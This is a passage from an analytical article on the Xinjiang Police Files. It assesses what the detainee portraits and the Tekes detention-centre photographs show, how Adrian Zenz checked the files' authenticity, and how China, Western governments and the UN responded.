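These documents show that Hikvision cameras supplied data to the platform, and IPVM concluded that their footage had led to the detention of specific people. The documents don't show how many of the county's 10,000 flags began with a camera. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) attributes the screening of all 23 million people in Xinjiang to Hikvision's cameras and software. According to Axios, that number comes from police documents about surveillance in general, and this surveillance also included phone data, checkpoints and DNA samples.

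Hikvision did not respond when Axios asked about the findings. It had previously called reports of its role in the crackdown "unsubstantiated", and in 2019 it told Reuters that it didn't know where or how its products were being used. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, Healy's white paper for IPVM, documents that the company won five police projects in Xinjiang in 2017 under contracts that required it to run the systems itself for years, in one county until 2040. Hikvision's claim is harder to believe of those projects, though it may be true of cameras sold by dealers.

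The company usually defends itself by citing a review of those five contracts by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. Hikvision has published one sentence of it, in which Prosper finds no intent "to knowingly engage in human rights abuses". But in a recording that Axios describes in *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), Prosper says he told the company that some of the contracts were a "problem" because they singled out Uyghurs as a group. None of the five projects was in Konasheher, so the review doesn't cover what IPVM found in the files. Hikvision has also accused IPVM of bias and bullying, but the Chinese police themselves named the company in their reports.

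### The portraits

The 5,074 portraits date from 6 January to 25 July 2018. Zenz identified 4,989 of the people in them, 4,565 adults and 424 minors. The spreadsheets contain at least two signs of detention for 2,884 people, including 15 minors. The youngest of these detainees was 15 in 2018, and the oldest was 73.

Police took the pictures at police stations and at the county detention centre. Most show part of the room. Female staff in civilian clothes watched the women, and police in riot gear with batons watched the men. Several of the men have their arms behind their backs and may be in handcuffs. A hundred portraits of men taken in April 2018 show the same metal door and thick bars at the detention centre. The same minder appears in 40 portraits of women, wearing a name tag from the county's "Vocational Skills Education and Training Centre". The spreadsheets list all but one of those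 women as detainees at the industrial park camp.

A police photograph does not by itself show that a person was detained. Police photographed Ghulam Tursun's wife and two of their children, aged seven and eight, on a February evening in 2018, and Zenz reports no detention for any of them. More than 400 of the minors lack two signs of detention. Many of the children wear the same jacket, perhaps to hide worn or dirty clothes, and some have a strained smile, as if an adult had told them to look cheerful.

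Zenz thinks the portraits were connected to a campaign, which officials called the "two items of work", to collect biometric data from much of the population. This would explain why they include young children. The dates only partly fit, because officials reported the campaign mostly complete by 24 May but the photography continued for two more months. At least some of the portraits came from the archive labelled "persons in re-education". Either the police used the label loosely, or more of the people in the portraits were detainees than the spreadsheets confirm.

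It is also unclear whether police photographed many of the individuals before or after detaining them. ICIJ writes that about 2,900 people had been in detention before police took their pictures, but Zenz's article makes that claim only for "at least some". The 2,884 confirmed detainees are 57 percent of the people photographed, but this figure can't be used as a detention rate because nobody knows how the police chose whom to photograph. The portraits show the faces of many people named in the spreadsheets, and the guards who stood beside them.

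### The Tekes photographs

The best-known pictures in the files come from the other county and show far more of life in custody. They were taken inside the Tekes County Detention Centre between 2017 and 2018. ICIJ describes the setting as "inside the camps", but the pictures alone aren't enough to rule out that the people in them were ordinary criminal suspects.

The centre probably also served for re-education. In September 2017, ten detainees in blue and yellow smocks sat in a basement cell and watched a televised speech by the governor of Ili Prefecture, while a guard with a large club stood nearby. Earlier that month, men and women stood in lines with sheets of paper, apparently singing or reciting. These activities resemble the political instruction in the camps. A retired Han police officer who served in Xinjiang also testified that the re-education centres were run just like criminal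 detention centres, so conditions in Tekes are indirect evidence of conditions in the camps.

The pictures of daily routine are the most valuable because they don't appear to show drills. In one, officials walk along a corridor and look down through grates into the cells. In another, from August 2018, a handcuffed elderly man receives an injection while two police officers stand by, one holding a wooden club. Several former camp detainees have described injections they did not consent to, but the photograph doesn't show what was in the syringe or whether the man agreed to the injection.

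The clubs are also much larger than the batons in the written camp procedures. Erbaqyt Otarbai, a Kazakh who was in a camp in another prefecture, described guards beating detainees with wooden clubs about 1.5 metres long. The clubs fit his account, but none of the Tekes pictures that Zenz or ICIJ describes shows a beating.

The most dramatic pictures show drills. In one, eight guards hold a prisoner on the ground while three others point assault rifles at him. In a series from 25 September 2018, officers rush in, put hoods, handcuffs and shackles on detainees, and question a young man in a "tiger chair", a metal chair that locks the hands and feet in place. The questioning was probably part of a drill, because it took place only about four minutes after the officers arrived, and Zenz treats the whole series as one drill. News organisations published the picture of it as an apparent interrogation.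 The young man may have been a real detainee or someone playing one. Either way, the picture is evidence that the centre had a tiger chair and that its officers practised using it.

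## How the files were checked and how governments responded

Zenz could not ask the police in Konasheher or Tekes to confirm that the photographs and spreadsheets were genuine, so he compared the files with one another and with outside sources. He accepts that this method has limits, because someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could forge documents based on published ones.

### Speeches and police documents

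The speech transcripts would have been the easiest part of the collection to forge, since they are plain Word documents without official formatting. Zenz found outside support for the occasions on which officials gave the speeches. Official reports on the event in Urumqi on 15 June 2018 match the title and setting of Zhao Kezhi's speech, and a regional chronicle confirms the title and date of Chen Quanguo's speech three days later. Chen's description of what Zhao had said also fits Zhao's transcript. The hacker took Zhao's speech from the Konasheher police computers and Chen's from the Tekes police computers, so the matching accounts come from two distant counties, although the same anonymous person supplied both. The transcript of an earlier speech by Chen gives a day and month but no year. Zenz dated it to 2017 because Chen mentioned that it was the third day of Ramadan.

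These checks confirm that the events took place, but not what was said at them. A forger could have learned from official reports when Zhao spoke, but not what he told the region's leaders in private. The wording does resemble that of earlier leaks. Chinese officials repeat fixed slogans, and all the longer instructions for the Konasheher camps cite Chen's "4+2" requirement, which demands "absolute security" in camps and prisons. The same slogan appears in the Xinjiang Papers, and nearly the same phrase appears in the China Cables. However, both leaks were public by the end of 2021, so a careful forger could have copied the wording.

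The files contain complete, unredacted page images of a classified central government document, which are harder to explain away. The document is one of the Xinjiang Papers, which had been public in full only as transcripts. Zenz also checked the biography of Memetsalijan Seley, Konasheher's second-highest police officer in 2018, against a government website in another county. The website gives the same date of birth, university degree, date of joining the Communist Party and post in the Konasheher police. Zenz could do little of this checking for junior officers, who rarely appear in public sources.

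### Camp layouts and the Tekes photographs

Zenz checked the files on the camps against construction tenders and satellite images. A 2017 tender was for a re-education school behind Konasheher's new detention centre, and satellite images show the new camp at that spot. The camp's escape plan divides it into four "study areas", each with its own security perimeter, and a staff list assigns police to four floors in each building. Images from August 2018 show the same number of buildings and floors as the files, along with the fenced yards and a police station at the main gate. The match rules out careless invention, but not a forgery based on the same images.

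The Tekes photographs contain camera metadata, the technical details that a camera saves with each picture. The photographs that Zenz reproduces all carry the serial number of one Canon camera. Their file numbers rise from 3337 in early September 2017 to 7750 in February 2018, then restart and reach 196 by August 2018. A camera in regular use would produce this pattern, since Canon's counter restarts after 9999. But metadata can be edited, so it isn't proof on its own.

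Der Spiegel's research team matched a February 2018 photograph of armed guards to a satellite image of the Tekes County Detention Centre, down to two grey doors. This is stronger evidence than the metadata, which someone could have typed in. The match shows where the photograph was taken, but not when, or whether the people in a given picture were detainees.

People who accept the pictures as genuine disagree about some details. Zenz identifies the official on the cell's television as the governor of Ili, while ChinaFile identifies him as chairman of the region's political advisory body. One of them may be wrong about his post, but that doesn't affect whether the photograph is real.

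### The portraits

The file name of each Konasheher portrait contains an ID number and the time of the picture. Three police spreadsheets list where and when officers photographed 3,242 of these people, and the times match those in the file names with very few exceptions. Zenz sorted the portraits by place and time and played them in quick succession. Pictures from the same session show the same wall marks, posters and doors. A forger would have had to photograph thousands of people in what look like police stations, or alter thousands of images consistently.

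Zenz also looked for the ID numbers in outside sources and found 209 matches:

| Source | Size | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials' files that Zenz obtained in 2019 | 1.4 million ID numbers | 195 |
| Xinjiang government web pages | 577,413 ID numbers | 9 |
| Exposed database of SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company | 725,499 people | 3 |
| Xinjiang Victims Database | 4,359 entries | 2 |

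The total is less impressive than it looks, because 195 of the matches come from another collection that Zenz gathered himself and only 14 come from elsewhere. Zenz argues that the low number counts against forgery, since a forger would probably have used many ID numbers that were already public. That is reasonable, but it means he could have presented either a high or a low number as support. A match also shows only that the ID number is real, not that it belongs to the person in the photograph.

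The more informative of the two matches in the Xinjiang Victims Database is the entry for Tunsagul Nurmemet, the young mother whom a court sentenced to 16 years. The database and the police files agree on her name, occupation, house number and month of detention. They differ on the name of her village, and the database places her in a camp without mentioning a sentence. These differences would make sense if the person who reported her case had only partial news.

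Some of the best evidence that the photographs are genuine came after publication, when Uyghurs abroad who had no part in Zenz's checks recognised relatives and acquaintances in them.

### Weak points and the case against forgery

Outsiders can't trace the files from the police computers to Zenz without relying on the hacker's word. The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the 'Xinjiang Police Files'* makes this objection, and adds that the "peer-reviewed" authentication is an article by Zenz himself, published on the day of the release. Both points are correct. Peer reviewers can judge whether his comparisons support his conclusions, but they can't establish how the hacker obtained the files.

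Unlike the Tekes photographs, the portraits have no camera metadata. Zenz suggests the police processed the images afterwards or used a camera connected directly to a computer. Some portraits are damaged. The hacker told Zenz the damage occurred when the files were decoded from base64, a way of writing images and other data as plain text. The damage fits that account, because an ordinary JPEG is stored from top to bottom, so an error partway through can leave the top intact and spoil the rest.

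A few portraits have the wrong ID number. An ID number shows a person's sex and date of birth, so Zenz's team sorted the pictures by age and sex and looked for faces that didn't match. They found, for example, young children with the ID numbers of older adults. Zenz says that the number of errors was small and that Xinjiang's government records often contain mistakes, but he gives no count. The test would miss a mix-up between two women of about the same age. These errors matter less for judging whether the files are forged than for families, who could find a relative's name under someone else's photograph.

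Zenz's main answer to sceptics is the amount of material. Besides the portraits and spreadsheets, the files include hundreds of photographs of police officers, training slides, and pictures from inside police stations and the county's command centre. He argues that only the Chinese government could have produced a fake on this scale. This is a strong argument against the idea that somebody invented the whole collection, but a weaker one against the possibility that somebody added a few false documents to a genuine collection. The unformatted speeches would have been the obvious place to do that. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the speeches deserve more caution than the portraits.

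Zenz defends this kind of research in *Return of the Pekingologist* (ChinaFile, 2026), an essay based on his article in the journal *Qualitative Research*. He argues that China has become so closed that scholars must again work as they did in the Cold War. Data security laws treat even routine information-gathering inside the country as possible espionage. Zenz thinks that "retreat is not an option" because governments and scholars still need to understand how the Chinese state works, and he offers research on Xinjiang as a model. That need is a good reason to use leaked documents when fieldwork is impossible, but it doesn't make any particular document more reliable. Independent checks become more important because few people can go and look.

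### Checks by other people

The media partners did their own investigations, including into where the photographs were taken. Der Spiegel's identification of the Tekes building is the clearest example, because anyone can repeat it by comparing the photograph with a satellite image.

ChinaFile's editors were more cautious, writing in a note to *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) that they had reviewed the speech transcripts but not independently verified them. They also reviewed how Zenz had checked the files and found his process "highly credible", which endorses his method but does not authenticate the files a second time. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, fact-checked China's denial but likewise described Zenz's own comparisons. Reports that repeat his results in this way are not further checks of the files.

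### China's reply

On 24 May 2022, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin whether the material came from Chinese police servers. Wang did not answer the question, but called the material "the latest example of the anti-China forces' smearing of Xinjiang" and spoke of "lies and rumors" (China's Foreign Ministry, 2022). The Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ and its partners that people in Xinjiang were living safe and happy lives, but did not respond to their specific questions about the files.

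The Xinjiang government's spokesperson, Elijan Anayat, gave a more detailed reply at a press conference in Beijing on 30 December 2022. According to *So-called 'Xinjiang police files' misled intl perception* (2022), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, he attacked Zenz's motives and employer and said that the files were full of misinformation. His main example was the 2,884 portraits of detainees. He said the authorities had looked into these people and found that an "overwhelming majority" were leading a normal life.

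This claim is compatible with the files, which date from 2018 and earlier, because someone who was in a camp in 2018 could easily have been home by the end of 2022. It is harder to reconcile with the long prison sentences in the spreadsheets. Tunsagul Nurmemet, for example, would still have been in prison unless she was released early. CGTN gives no figure for the "overwhelming majority" and says nothing about the others. But officials must have identified these people to find out how they were living, so the reply supports the view that the portraits show real residents.

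In April 2021, Chinese officials said that 1,342 of 12,050 people in the Xinjiang Victims Database did not exist, 6,962 were living normally and 3,244 had criminal convictions. CGTN reports no similar claim that any of the people in the Xinjiang Police Files portraits were made up.

Zenz took the press conference as indirect confirmation. In *CFU Condemns “Spokesperson of the People’s Government of XUAR’s” Response* (2023), a press release from the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, he says that officials attacked only his interpretation and did not call the files fabricated. That goes too far, because Anayat did say that the files themselves contained misinformation. But neither CGTN nor Campaign for Uyghurs reports that Anayat identified a forged document. If the Chinese government had planted false files to embarrass researchers, the press conference would have been a good time to reveal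 it.

China had also responded in writing to the UN. China Daily's *Fight against Terrorism and Extremism in Xinjiang* (2022) presents the long official reply, and Zenz says three of its pages deal with the police files. According to him, the authorities state that the two Konasheher camps are now ordinary vocational schools and provide recent pictures. Zenz's article had already noted that the new camp lost its visible security features by May 2019, so pictures of a school in 2022 can't establish what the building was in 2018.

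### Western governments and the Bachelet visit

The American, British and German governments treated the files as credible from the first day. Ned Price, the US State Department's spokesperson, said the files were further evidence of genocide and crimes against humanity. ICIJ reports that he found it "difficult to imagine" that the campaign lacked approval from the top of the Chinese government. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs' Statement on Release of Xinjiang Police Files* (2022) went further and said that the files highlighted Xi's own role and showed that the authorities detained people for their identity, not for specific crimes.

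In the UK government's *China's human rights violations in Xinjiang* (2022), the foreign secretary, Liz Truss, described the details as shocking and said they added to an "already extensive body of evidence". Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, raised the files in a video call with her Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, and asked for a transparent investigation. Her request was a direct diplomatic response to the release, while the American and British statements mostly repeated existing positions with new evidence.

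The files were released during a visit to China by Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. China had invited her in 2018, and the two sides had already agreed on the terms in March 2022. She met Wang Yi on 23 May, the day before publication, and then travelled to Guangdong and Xinjiang. Truss demanded "full and unfettered access" for her, and the US commission urged her to confront Chinese officials with the files. China's Foreign Ministry called the trip an opportunity to "clarify misinformation" and rejected the idea of an investigation. It later denied restricting her visit and said that she herself had spoken of unsupervised meetings.

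### The UN assessment

Bachelet's office, known as OHCHR, published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. OHCHR (2022) concluded that China had committed "serious human rights violations", including large-scale arbitrary detention between 2017 and 2019. It said these violations "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

OHCHR names the Xinjiang Police Files in a footnote, alongside the China Cables, the Xinjiang Papers, the Karakax List and the Urumqi Police Database. It took steps to verify "a number of these documents" and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify others, although it had no indication that they were false. The UN therefore did not authenticate the police files as a whole. The footnote doesn't specify which documents belong in which group, so it is unclear whether OHCHR verified Zhao's speech or the detention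 spreadsheets.

No finding in the OHCHR assessment depends on a leaked document alone. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. None of those who had been in the camps said they could leave, and two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. Official statistics also showed that courts in Xinjiang sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, over ten times as many as in 2016.

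OHCHR used the police files to support such evidence, citing them on the shackling of detainees, the orders to shoot escapees and the reasons for detention. It cited Zhao's figures on new prison places alongside satellite images of a detention centre in Urumqi, which grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020. It mentioned the Konasheher detention rate but wrote that people were "allegedly" in detention, and declined to confirm any estimate for the whole region. One footnote is mistaken or at least imprecise, because it describes photographs of armed guards as coming from the re-education camps, but the best-known ones come from the Tekes detention centre.

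OHCHR would probably have reached much the same conclusions in its assessment without the files. It had been seeking access to Xinjiang since 2018 and had sent China a detailed request for information in March 2021, more than a year before the release. With the files, OHCHR could compare written police instructions with what former detainees said.

### After the assessment

Chinese officials rejected the assessment at a press conference in Geneva on 22 September 2022. One of them, Xu Guixiang, said that it rested on a "presumption of guilt" and consisted mostly of disinformation (Manila Bulletin, *China steps up offensive at UN to tell Xinjiang truth*, 2022). On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council voted on whether to debate the findings, not on whether the evidence was sound, and rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

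OHCHR continued to press China but made limited progress. In August 2024 it issued a public statement on its work. The human rights organisation ISHR summarises the statement in *Two years after Xinjiang findings, UN reports ‘limited access to information’*, highlighting the office's difficulty in getting information and the reprisals against activists.

In written testimony for a committee of the US House of Representatives, Zenz (2023) cited the files, along with the earlier leaks, as evidence of the leadership's attitudes and of how officials carried out the policy. He put the collection at around 100,000 files, up from the "tens of thousands" in his 2022 article. IPVM researchers used the police reports to trace how Hikvision cameras supplied the IJOP.

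President Joe Biden signed the main American trade measure, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in December 2021, five months before the files were released, so the release did not prompt it. The act, which presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars their import, took effect in June 2022, as Human Rights Watch notes. The US State Department's *2022 Report on International Religious Freedom* lists it among a wider set of tools, including sanctions, visa restrictions and export controls. The US had also kept its officials away from the Beijing Winter Olympics in February 2022, three months before the files were published, citing "ongoing genocide".
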